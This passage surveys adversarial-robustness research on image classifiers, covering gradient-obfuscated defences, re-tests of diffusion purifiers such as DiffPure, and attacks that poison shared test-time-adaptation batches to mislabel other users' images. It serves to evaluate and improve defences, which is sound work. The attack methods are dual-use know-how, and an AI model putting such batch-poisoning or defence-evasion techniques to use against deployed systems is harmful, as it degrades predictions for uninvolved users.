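$$\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(g(x)),y\big)=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z\,\ell\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The matrix $J_g$ describes how the purified image responds to each input pixel. If the purifier runs in many steps, $J_g$ is a product of many matrices. If each step shrinks the gradient to 0.8 of its size, about two ten-billionths of it is left after 100 steps. If each step enlarges the gradient, the gradient explodes. Storing every step for the calculation can also take more memory than a graphics processor has.

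Testers often avoided the calculation with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real purifier forwards but replaces it with a simpler function, usually the identity, when computing gradients. Using the identity assumes $J_g=I$, which is reasonable if purification barely changes the image. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approximation is fairly accurate for blurring and JPEG compression but poor for diffusion models, which substantially alter even clean images. A BPDA attack may therefore fail only because the approximation is poor.

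The re-tests show how much measured accuracy depends on how the attack computes its gradients. Closed-loop control's developers had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, because its gradients were too hard to compute and it would have to force the offsets to zero. Croce and colleagues held the offsets fixed while computing each gradient. In their reproduction of the defence, accuracy was 34.5% under the original kind of attack, 9.5% under theirs, and 5.6% with a stronger search. For SOAP, they averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the last one. ADP needed no approximation, because its ten steps are ordinary network operations that can be differentiated directly.

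### Randomness and transferred attacks

Attackers usually average a randomised defence's gradients over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Against ADP, Croce and colleagues averaged 200 runs at each step. This averaging, combined with direct gradients, cut measured accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7% in only ten attack steps.

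Several developers had instead computed perturbations on the base model and transferred them to the defended one. Such a test can be informative, but AutoAttack's software made it misleading. By default, the software returns the original photograph if the model already misclassifies it or the attack fails. Since natural supervision's base model resisted the attack on 59.4% of photographs, at least that share of the transferred images had no perturbation. The rest often lay just beyond the decision boundary, because AutoAttack doesn't make a wrong answer more confident once it has found one. Almost any change to such an image might restore the right label. The defended model therefore started with nearly all of the base model's score and could easily add to it.

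Keeping the perturbations from failed attacks lowered SODEF's measured accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%, which removed its apparent gain even though the attack still used no knowledge of the defence. Natural supervision's accuracy was 67.0% on AutoAttack's output, 63.9% when every photograph carried its most damaging perturbation, and 58.4% under an attack on the complete defence.

### Why raising confidence cannot move a decision boundary

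A one-dimensional example shows why the anti-adversary method's measured gain was an artefact. Let a classifier label a number $x$ as "cat" if it is positive and "dog" if it is negative, with a cat probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. A defence that raises confidence in the current label moves positive numbers up and negative numbers down, say by 10:

$$x'=x+10\,\mathrm{sign}(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{sign}(x')=\mathrm{sign}(x).$$

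The label never changes, so the boundary stays at zero and every perturbation that crossed it before still does. An attacker who starts with a cat at $x=1$ must move the input the same distance to cross the boundary as without the defence.

The probabilities do change. Moving from $x=1$ to $x=0.1$ lowers the undefended model's cat probability from 0.73 to 0.52, so an attacker can see that the search is going the right way. In the defended model, the same move lowers it from 0.99998 to 0.99996. Rounding can hide such a small difference from attacks that compare scores. Rounding does not protect against perturbations transferred from the base model, which lowered both models' accuracy to 63.7% in Croce and colleagues' test.

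In the developers' own results, one of their attacks, which uses only the predicted label, left both the defended and the undefended model at 86.0% accuracy, barely below the 88.0% that the model scored on clean photographs. This attack was too weak to test the defence, because it hardly hurt the undefended model.

### Checks for adaptive defences

Croce and colleagues found no single attack that worked best on all nine defences, so they recommended a set of checks:

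1. Transfer attacks from the base model and from other public models, keeping perturbations that raised the loss without changing the label.
2. Run black-box attacks that use scores and others that use only labels, and check that the defended model beats its base model under both.
3. Attack the complete defence with gradients wherever possible, using several losses and several starting points.
4. If the gradients vanish or do not exist, try several approximations, including gradients at intermediate steps.
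5. Average over the defence's randomness, or fix the random seed to see what the optimisation contributes on its own.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and confirm that it does more damage than general ones.

The published results had already failed some of these checks. When natural supervision and AID-purifier were tested by their developers, adaptive attacks were no more effective than simpler ones. In SOAP's evaluation, a one-step attack often did more damage than one with many steps, which suggests that the longer search was broken. Croce and colleagues also ask developers to weigh any gain against the extra computation. Passing the checks does not prove a defence robust, as the history of diffusion purification shows.

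### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build a purifier called DiffPure. It first mixes the photograph with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

then runs the diffusion model's denoising process from that point and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The time $t^*$ sets how much noise goes in, and $\alpha$ falls as $t^*$ rises.

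In the main CIFAR-10 setting, $\alpha$ is about 0.9. With pixel values scaled to run from $-1$ to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, or 41 brightness steps, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8 steps. The noise should mask the perturbation but leave shapes that are large enough for the model to rebuild. Too little noise leaves part of the attack in place, and too much may lead the model to rebuild a cat as a dog.

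Nie and colleagues support the idea by proving that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked photographs never increases as noise is added. The theorem concerns whole distributions of noisy images, and Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that it does not guarantee that the rebuilt image belongs to the original class. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purifiers respond to small changes, and the maps suggest that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often smooth or redirect it.

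In the first evaluations, DiffPure outperformed adversarial training. With a normally trained classifier, it scored 70.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, against 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data. On ImageNet, it led by three to eight points at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Its lead was largest on attacks not used in adversarial training. Against an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing individual pixel values, DiffPure scored 55.0%, while a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations scored 4.8%.

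Nie and colleagues knew of the 2022 re-tests and evaluated their defence carefully. They averaged over 20 random draws, ran black-box attacks and computed gradients through the full denoising process. To save memory, they used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards instead of storing every step. When they replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one from the same diffusion model, robust accuracy dropped from 70.6% to 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but it could also mean that randomness was weakening the attack used in the test.

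### Better gradients, lower scores

The adjoint method is exact in theory, but it depends on a numerical solver whose errors can make the gradient inaccurate. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead used a surrogate that runs the same purification in few enough denoising steps to fit in memory, and differentiated through it directly. Under projected gradient descent with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% with adjoint gradients to 46.8% with the surrogate. AutoAttack with the same surrogate gradients still gave 63.6%, so the standard benchmark attack was too weak for this kind of defence. Adversarially trained networks of the same architecture scored about 65% or 66% under projected gradient descent.

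GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, guides each denoising step so that the result stays similar to the input. Under BPDA, guidance seemed to make little difference, with all versions scoring between 74% and 76%. With direct gradients, the unguided version scored 38.4%, the standard guided version 24.1%, and a version with another similarity measure 6.9%. Guidance can preserve some of the perturbation along with the photograph.

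Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but in Lee and Kim's test it lowered one such classifier's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%.

Other teams found similar weaknesses. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure with full gradients and measured robust accuracy between 41% and 46%, depending on the denoising method. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also computed exact gradients and found both DiffPure and GDMP less robust than their developers had claimed. *DiffAttack* (2023) tried to avoid the gradient problem by adding losses at intermediate denoising steps.

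In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found errors in the gradient code that these later tests relied on. Some implementations averaged too few random draws, and some called the denoiser at slightly different times in the forward and backward calculations because of rounding. None accounted for the input's influence through the guidance term. With the gradients corrected, DiffAttack's extra losses gave no consistent advantage, and on one ImageNet classifier the plain attack did 9.4 points more damage.

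The guidance error mattered most for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Without the gradient through that guide, the attacker has almost no information about how to change the input. MimicDiffusion's developers had reported more than 92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the gradient restored, robust accuracy was below 28%, even when the system took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

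Kassis and colleagues also challenge the basic argument for diffusion purification, which assumes that the denoiser always leads back to natural images of the right class. The denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can choose an input that steers it towards an image of the wrong class. They prove that a gradient attack on the complete system does this automatically. The theorem doesn't establish how often the attack will succeed, so the case against purification still depends on the measurements.

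### One purification or many

DiffPure draws new noise each time it purifies an image, but most early evaluations purified the final attacked image only once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this underestimates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit the same input.

Suppose each purification of an attacked photograph independently gives the right label with a probability of 0.9. The photograph then counts as robust 90% of the time if it is tested once, 35% of the time if all ten trials must be right, and more than 99% of the time if a majority vote over ten trials decides the label. A static model scores the same on all three measures because it always gives the same answer for the same photograph.

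Kassis and colleagues measured all three for DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images. The table lists their results alongside the earlier ones, all at 8/255. Classifier size varies between rows, so small differences mean little.

| Test of DiffPure | How purification counts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradients | One purification | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, surrogate gradients | One purification | 46.8% |
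| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients | One purification | 48.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients | All ten must be right | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients | Majority of ten | 39.5% |

The all-ten measure suits a spam filter that a sender can try repeatedly, but it is too harsh for a system that receives each input only once. Even with the majority vote, which repeats an already slow computation ten times, DiffPure scores far below an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, which scored 66.1% under AutoAttack in Lee and Kim's comparison. DiffPure does, however, protect a normally trained classifier that would otherwise score zero.

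Kassis and colleagues went on to defeat the majority vote almost completely, reducing the accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP to between 0% and 3.1%. Their attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of by 8/255, so these figures are not comparable with results under the 8/255 limit. The same attack cut an adversarially trained network to 0.8%, so both kinds of defence share this weakness.

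A failed attack on a diffusion purifier can use a lot of compute and still prove little about the purifier's robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes training a separate network to imitate a purifier, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. The resulting attack left accuracy at nearly 70%. A second attack used projected gradient descent on a weaker purifier with nine denoising steps. It took two days on two GPUs and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%.

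### Replies from the defenders

Lee and Kim also proposed an improved purifier. It purifies each photograph eight times, starting with little noise and ending with more, and combines ten such runs. It scored 55.8% on CIFAR-10, nine points above DiffPure but still about ten below adversarial training. On ImageNet, it reached 42.2%, against 39.1% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison. This is one of the few cases where purification has come out ahead under direct gradients, but the ImageNet attack ran for only 20 steps, a tenth as many as on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues timed the method at 47 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

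*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) tries to make the guidance robust. It reports that, under Lee and Kim's protocol, ordinary guidance lowers robust accuracy by 22.8 points while its robust version raises it by 17.2 points. Kassis and colleagues found that earlier attack code ignored the gradient through guidance, so this gain needs to be tested with an attack that includes this gradient.

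Nguyen and colleagues' own method, NADD, uses much more noise and corrects the image during denoising to keep it close to the input. It takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet photograph and scored 44.2% under AutoAttack, which they call a record for both purification and adversarial training. The speed is a clear improvement, but the score is not a record across both, because the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench scores 62.1% at the same budget. Lee and Kim also found AutoAttack too weak for testing diffusion purifiers, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves conjecture that the extra noise helps by misleading white-box attacks.

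The opposite approach is to remove the randomness. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) argues that a purifier should withstand even an attacker who knows its random draws, a stronger opponent than the usual white-box attacker. The method searches near the input for an image that a denoiser can reconstruct well after noise is added. It fixes the noise samples in advance, so the whole system is a deterministic function of the input. The paper reports significant gains over earlier purifiers against this stronger attacker. A deterministic purifier is easier to test because the results don't need to be averaged over random draws, but its iterations can still hide gradients.

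The highest recent scores come from purifiers that optimise the image against a diffusion model instead of running the denoising process once. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, denoise the current image at two or three noise levels. Heavy noise gives a smooth version with little trace of the attack, and light noise restores detail. With $u_c$ for the coarse version and $u_f$ for the fine one, the method moves the image towards

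$$u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c).$$

Setting $\gamma$ above 1 exaggerates the detail that the coarse version lost. The two-level version scored about 87% on CIFAR-10 with $\gamma=1.5$, against 73.6% with $\gamma=0.5$, which left the image too blurred. In the main comparison, with a normally trained classifier, it scored 88.3%, and 93.4% on clean photographs. The best static model on RobustBench scores 75.3%.

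That result did not hold under a more complete attack. The main test approximated the gradient through the optimisation with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the whole process, the same defence scored 71.1%. In the main test, the defence also appeared much less robust to $\ell_2$ perturbations (69.2%) than to $\ell_\infty$ ones (88.3%), while every other purifier in the comparison showed the reverse. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute this to the smoother shape of $\ell_2$ perturbations, but it could also mean that the $\ell_\infty$ attack missed some perturbations that would have defeated the defence.

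A version that adds a component from AAOpt, the same developers' 2025 method, has held up better. The component learns what adversarial perturbations look like from generated examples. The combination scored 87.5% under the full AutoAttack test and 90.1% under Kassis and colleagues' smooth attack, while AAOpt alone scored about 85% in both. These tests used 128 and 64 photographs respectively. Sampling error on 128 photographs is about three points, too small to explain a twelve-point lead over the best static model. An attack that misses successful perturbations could explain it, as it did for DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. All the figures come from the defences' own developers. AAOpt also needs attack examples, so it loses part of purification's original appeal, which was to work without knowing the attack.

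## Why a defence built for one kind of shift can fail against the other

Test-time adaptation makes models much more accurate on corrupted images, yet none of the nine adaptive defences that Croce and colleagues attacked made a robust model more robust. The results differ because adaptation relies on assumptions about where a shift comes from, which hold for shifts caused by weather or cameras but not for those caused by an attacker. Adversarial training is limited because it prepares a model for one set of perturbations, and most real-world shifts lie outside that set.

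### What adaptation assumes

The case for adapting to real-world shift has four premises:

1. The shift does not depend on the defence. Fog doesn't thicken where a particular network is weak.
2. The test inputs carry information about the shift.
3. Many inputs share the same shift, so what a model learns from some of them helps with the others.
4. Confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones, so a model can improve by becoming more confident.

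An attacker who knows the defence breaks the first premise and can then undermine the other three. The inputs still carry information, but the attacker has planted some of it. The attacker can also give each image its own perturbation, which leaves no common error to correct, or distort a few images so strongly that the correction works for neither them nor the rest of the batch. Finally, the attacker can search for perturbations that cause confident mistakes as easily as for ones that cause uncertain mistakes.

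A confident mistake starts with the attacked image. Entropy minimisation then reinforces the mistake, so online adaptation can cause errors on later images too. Planted information, by contrast, causes errors on images that the attacker never touched.

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how the benefit of adaptation turns into a cost. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training a network on three of the styles and testing it on the fourth. The attacker computed perturbations of up to 8/255 on a separate model, without access to the deployed one. These are the averages over the four styles:

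| Share of images attacked | No adaptation | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.1% | 85.4% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 37.6% | 27.8% |

A straight line between the first two rows puts the break-even point at about a quarter of the images attacked. The pattern did not hold for every style. On cartoons, Tent still led by 35.6% to 22.9% when every image was attacked.

### Malicious inputs in a shared batch

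A static model classifies each image alone, so one user's images cannot affect the predictions for another's. Adapting to a batch removes that separation. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed how much harm this can do.

A single batch-normalisation channel shows the mechanism. Suppose a batch has 190 ordinary images, on which the channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ten malicious images with a value of 20. The batch mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation about 4.5. An ordinary image with a strong signal of 2 then comes out of the layer as

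$$\frac{2-1}{4.5}\approx 0.22.$$

Nobody has altered that image, but later layers receive about a ninth of its signal.

In Wu and colleagues' main setting, the attacker knows the model's parameters just before the model adapts and can see but not change the other images in the batch. The attacker uses gradients to search for malicious images that make the adapted model misclassify the others. The malicious images may contain any valid pixel values, because the attacker doesn't care how the model labels them. The tests used batches of 200 and medium-severity corruptions. The table gives the error on untouched images, without and with the attack.

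| Test | Malicious share of batch | New normalisation statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 10.7% → 28.0% | 10.5% → 27.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 34.5% → 58.4% | 33.3% → 54.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 47.8% → 79.0% | 45.5% → 75.0% |

An attacker can also try to make the model give one untouched image a chosen wrong label. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 achieved this in 93% to 99% of trials, across six adaptation methods. CIFAR-10-C was harder to attack, with ten malicious images succeeding in about a quarter of trials and forty in 83% to 93%. The attack can also be hard to notice. In one CIFAR-10-C test, it succeeded in more than 75% of trials while lowering accuracy on the rest of the batch by only about 2 points.

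The attack often worked even when the attacker could not see the other images in the batch and had to guess at them. On noisy ImageNet photographs, five malicious images then succeeded in 44% to 64% of trials, compared with 72% to 92% when the attacker could see the rest of the batch. With ten malicious images, guessing still succeeded in at least 84% of trials.

Wu and colleagues tested three mitigations on ImageNet-C:

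- **An adversarially trained base model.** With eight malicious images, this cut the attack's success rate by about 80 points. With 32, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.
- **Mixing the batch statistics with the stored ones.** In the example above, an equal mix would raise the ordinary image's signal from 0.22 to 0.46. Combined with a robust base model, mixing brought the success rate of 20 malicious images down to about 20%, with little loss of accuracy on corrupted images.
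- **Using only stored statistics in the last few layers,** where the attack distorts the signals most. This cut the success rate on an ordinary model by a further 40 points or so.

None of these removes the weakness, because a larger share of malicious images can still overcome them. Methods that adapt to one image at a time and then reset, such as MEMO, avoid the weakness entirely, but they lose most of the benefit of using a batch.

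### Poisoning under tighter rules

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such results exaggerate the danger. An adapting model typically runs on a provider's servers, where its parameters keep changing and customers cannot see one another's images. They assume an attacker who knows only the original model and the adapting model's outputs for the attacker's own images, which are mixed with other customers' images.

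The experiments used two kinds of poisoned image. One leaves the model very uncertain, which produces large updates, and the other makes it confident in a wrong label. The table shows error on ordinary users' images at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C.

| Method | No attack | Uncertain poison | Confident poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
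| EATA | 18.0% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Tent did worse than no adaptation, even against this weaker attacker. EATA ignores images on which the model is uncertain, which helped against the first kind of poison but much less against the second. Error hardly changed for CoTTA and ROID, which keep a slowly moving average of the model's weights. The contrast was smaller on ImageNet-C, where the worst attack on each raised CoTTA's error from 63.0% to 68.8% and ROID's from 53.4% to 59.9%. Tent's error there was 78.0% when poisoned, still below the unadapted model's 82.1%.

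Su and colleagues then added safeguards to plain entropy minimisation one at a time. Discarding uncertain images cut the error under uncertain poison from 73.9% to 35.9%, but under confident poison only from 54.1% to 46.2%. Requiring consistent predictions across altered copies of each image lowered both errors to between 20% and 24%, and averaging the weights over time lowered them to about 20%, close to Tent's error without an attack. A confidence filter alone is thus a poor safeguard, because it works only if confident predictions are usually correct, which an attacker can prevent.

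Filtering out odd-looking images may not help much either. The confident poison did much more damage when the attack kept the poisoned images similar to ordinary ones in the network's internal features. Tent's error was 54.1% with that constraint and 20.2% without it.

The result for CoTTA and ROID is encouraging, but neither kind of poison was designed to defeat averaged weights, and the re-tests of purification showed how much an attack built for a specific defence can change the outcome. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a different kind of attack, which causes errors only on inputs carrying a chosen trigger while other predictions look normal. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to systems where many devices each adapt a shared model to their own users.

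### SAFER and the attacker it was built for

SAFER, Koziak and Guo's own defence, is added to an existing adaptation method. It makes four randomly altered copies of each image. The alterations to each copy include blurring or removing fine detail, where small perturbations tend to lie. SAFER then compares the network's features across the original and the four copies, drops the version that agrees least with the others and takes a weighted average of the remaining predictions. The adaptation method learns from this average instead of the prediction for the original image.

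On PACS with every image attacked, SAFER raised Tent's accuracy from 27.8% to 79.8%, while lowering accuracy on clean images by less than a percentage point. SAFER's elaborate averaging explains only a small part of that gain, since just compressing each image as a JPEG before adapting raised accuracy to 75.8%.

These results are for perturbations computed on another model and then transferred. Koziak and Guo also tested SAFER against an attacker who knows about the random alterations and computes gradients through them. On the paintings, SAFER kept accuracy at 73% against the transferred perturbations. Under the new attack, accuracy fell to 13–18% with one random draw per step, and to 6% or 7% with eight draws. Changing how SAFER combined the predictions made almost no difference, which suggests that the weakness comes from relying on random alterations.

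Koziak and Guo state that their gains are "specific to the black-box transfer threat model", and they leave defences against a fully informed attacker to future work. They defend the narrower setting as the realistic one for a deployed system and the one in which researchers first identified the risks of adaptation. The second reason is mistaken, because Wu and colleagues' main attacker had white-box access. The first is reasonable for a model whose details stay secret, but an attacker who learns only that the system uses SAFER already has a reason to try the stronger attack.

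### Adversarial training under real-world shift

The same experiments included a static, adversarially trained network. Attacks barely affected its accuracy, which averaged 58.1% on clean images in an unseen style and 57.8% when every image was attacked. But the ordinary network scored 80.1% on the clean images, and the robust network trailed it by 23 and 25 points on two other collections. Some of this gap is the clean accuracy that adversarial training usually loses, and tests on unseen styles alone cannot separate that loss from any extra harm the training does under shift.

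Two studies measured accuracy on clean, shifted and attacked images. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) evaluated 706 robust models. For CIFAR-10, their accuracy on shifted images gives equal weight to four natural test sets and the 75 standard corruptions. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five sets of small medical images and tested them on corrupted versions. Results for two of these sets appear below. The attack budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the medical images.

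| Images | Training | Clean | Shifted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, most robust model | 93.3% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | For corruptions, best model | 96.6% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 0% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57–74% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% | 57–74% |

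The range in the last column covers all five medical datasets. On CIFAR-10, each kind of training performs best on the test it was designed for. The corruption-trained model leads by 7.5 points on shifted images but has almost no defence against attack.

On the medical images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by up to 12 points and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. It gave the best result except on a set of chest X-rays for pneumonia. The gains were large partly because the ordinary networks used for comparison had no training aimed at corruptions. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that data augmentation might narrow the gap. They did not test natural shifts, such as images from another hospital.

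Real-world shift also weakens the protection against attack. When Li and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images that had already shifted, robust accuracy was 18 points lower on average than on ordinary test images, and 30 points lower in fog. The most robust model dropped from 70.8% to 44.5%. Across models, robust accuracy on the natural test sets follows a nearly straight line,

$$\text{robust accuracy after shift}\approx 0.64\times\text{robust accuracy before}-6.3,$$

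with both sides in percentage points. Ten more points on the standard leaderboard therefore bring about six on naturally shifted images.

### Why robust models can rely more on backgrounds

Corruptions and natural shifts can affect a robust model differently. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones. On ImageNet-C, the robust networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their lower clean accuracy. They lost more than that on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects taken in people's homes, against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles.

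Corruptions blur or darken both the object and its background, so the background still helps identify the object. ObjectNet breaks the link between objects and their usual backgrounds. In another test, Moayeri and colleagues replaced each background with one from a random class. The most heavily trained robust ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the ordinary one lost 9.7%.

A linear model shows why resisting an attacker can encourage this. Suppose a model adds up features with weights $\theta$. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can change the total by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$. If an object feature and a background feature always agree in training, the model can put a weight of 1 on the object or ½ on each, and its predictions are the same. The attacker's maximum effect is $\varepsilon$ in the first case and

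$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac14}\approx0.71\,\varepsilon$$

in the second. Using the background makes the model harder to attack as long as the two features go on agreeing.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker's maximum effect is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 whether or not the weight is split, so splitting it doesn't help. Splitting does help if the background feature has larger values, because a smaller weight on it then contributes as much to the output. The experiments broadly fit this account. In the background-swapping test, nine of the ten networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, compared with only five of the ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

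The effect can reverse. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that training on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can reduce reliance on a misleading feature when the feature's correlation with the label is moderate, or when the correlation is very strong and the genuine feature is easy to learn. The evidence comes from linear classifiers and synthetic data, so it shows that the trade-off isn't universal, but not how often real networks avoid it.

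### One problem with uncertainty sets of different sizes?

One might object that the division between real-world and worst-case shift is artificial, because distributionally robust optimisation covers both with one formula. On this view, a defence fails when the shift lies outside the permitted set $\mathcal U$ it was built for, and the remedy is to choose a better set.

This explains why neither adversarial training nor AugMix covers both kinds of shift, and also suggests useful methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains classifiers against the worst snow, brightness or contrast that a learned model of such conditions can produce, and reports stronger performance under that kind of variation. However, the sets differ in shape as well as size. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Li and colleagues' comparison scored 35.8% on average against six attacks it had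 not been trained on.

An opponent who responds to the defence can make it fail without enlarging the set of possible conditions. Suppose a camera may meet two conditions, day and night. A day model is 95% accurate by day and 55% at night, a night model is the reverse, and a compromise model is 80% accurate in both. A developer who must commit to one model gets the best worst-case accuracy, 80%, from the compromise. An adaptive system that recognises the condition from the brightness of the batch and picks the matching model is 95% accurate. If an attacker slips enough dark images into a daytime batch, the system picks the night model and its accuracy on the ordinary images falls to 55%, even though the camera still faces only the same two conditions.

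The difference between 80% and 95% comes from the order of moves. In general,

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\,\min_f R_Q(f)\ \le\ \min_f\,\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U} R_Q(f).$$

Test-time adaptation tries to fit a model to a shift that has already occurred. In the worst-case setting, the defender commits to a model first, and the worst shift for that model follows. An adaptive defence facing a white-box attacker is also in the worst-case setting, because the defender has committed to an update rule and the attacker can choose the shift knowing that rule.

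The single formula still works if $f$ stands for the whole update rule and $\mathcal U$ for all the streams of data that an attacker could produce. It would then correctly favour the compromise model over the deceived adaptive one. But the developer would have to specify which inputs the attacker controls and what the attacker knows, and neither follows from a list of likely conditions. Testing would also have to change. ImageNet-C gives every model the same images, so adding more corruptions would not make it a test against an attacker who responds to the defence. Such a test requires a new search for attacks on each defence.

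## Comparing defences that use different data, labels and computing time

Real-world shift involves no attacker who responds to the choice of defence, so a tester can give every defence the same images. The comparison can still be unfair, because one model may have already trained on those images, another may process 64 of them before making a prediction, and a third may take fifty times as long to run as the model it started from. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (Su, Xu and Jia, 2022) complains that research on test-time adaptation often ends up "comparing apples and oranges".

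### What each setting allows

Researchers call the training distribution the source and the distribution encountered in use the target. The table shows what five common settings permit. It draws on definitions by Liang and colleagues, by Wang and colleagues (who introduced Tent), and in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022). A pass is one run of the network on an input.

| Setting | Labelled source data | Unlabelled target data before use | Current test batch | Stream history | Target labels for tuning | Outside models | Time per input |
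|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Yes, often from several domains | No | Only to classify | No | No, though some tests use them | Pretrained starting weights are usual | One pass |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Yes | Yes | Only to classify | No | No | Not specified | One pass |
| Source-free adaptation | Only through the trained model | Yes, usually many times over | Only to classify | No | No | Not specified | One pass |
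| Test-time training | Yes, before use | No | Yes | Online version only | No | Not specified | One or more gradient steps |
| Fully test-time adaptation | Only through the trained model | No | Yes | Online version only | No | No, on a strict reading | From one pass to hundreds |

Benchmarks for domain adaptation and source-free adaptation usually use the test images themselves as the unlabelled target data. The survey *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) calls most source-free methods "training-time adaptation" because they need the target data in advance.

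Some methods do not fit their row. Researchers usually list EATA under fully test-time adaptation, but it uses 2,000 source images to decide which parameters to protect from change. Su, Xu and Jia's own method, TTAC, stores the mean and covariance of each class's features in the source data. The three researchers argue that this summary takes little space and reveals nothing private. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023), calls this approach "source-light" and adds a strictly source-free version for fair comparison.

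Su, Xu and Jia propose comparing methods only when they match on two properties: whether a method must answer each input before later ones arrive, and whether it requires changes to the original training. This removes the worst mismatches, but the matched methods may still differ in tuning, use of outside models and computing time, which can change a ranking just as much.

### Whether test inputs are an unfair advantage

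A static model classifies one image at a time, while an adapting model may receive 200 images that the tester has grouped by corruption. This grouping gives the adapting model extra information. When Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruptions together, nearly all the benefit of new normalisation statistics disappeared. Part of an adaptation score therefore reflects how the tester arranged the images. A training-time method could also have used those images if the rules had allowed it, so the natural comparison is with domain adaptation rather than with a model that has never seen the target data.

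On the other hand, test inputs carry no labels, and any deployed system receives them anyway. A static model does not use the information in them, and a rule against learning from them would forbid test-time adaptation itself. Wang and colleagues add that a developer often cannot collect target images in advance, because nobody foresaw the conditions, and may not have the source data either, for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit.

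Each argument is right for some deployments. The advantage is fair if the real system would have the same inputs, grouped in the same way, when it has to answer. A hospital that classifies a day's slides overnight can look at all of them first, but a car can't wait for the next hundred frames before it responds.

By this standard, one of Tent's best-known results applies to the hospital. Its 14.3% error on CIFAR-10-C comes from an offline version that updates the model on the test images before classifying them. Wang and colleagues chose this version to match the domain adaptation methods they compared it with. On ImageNet-C they report 44.0% error online and 42.3% offline, so updating on the images first reduced error by 1.7 percentage points.

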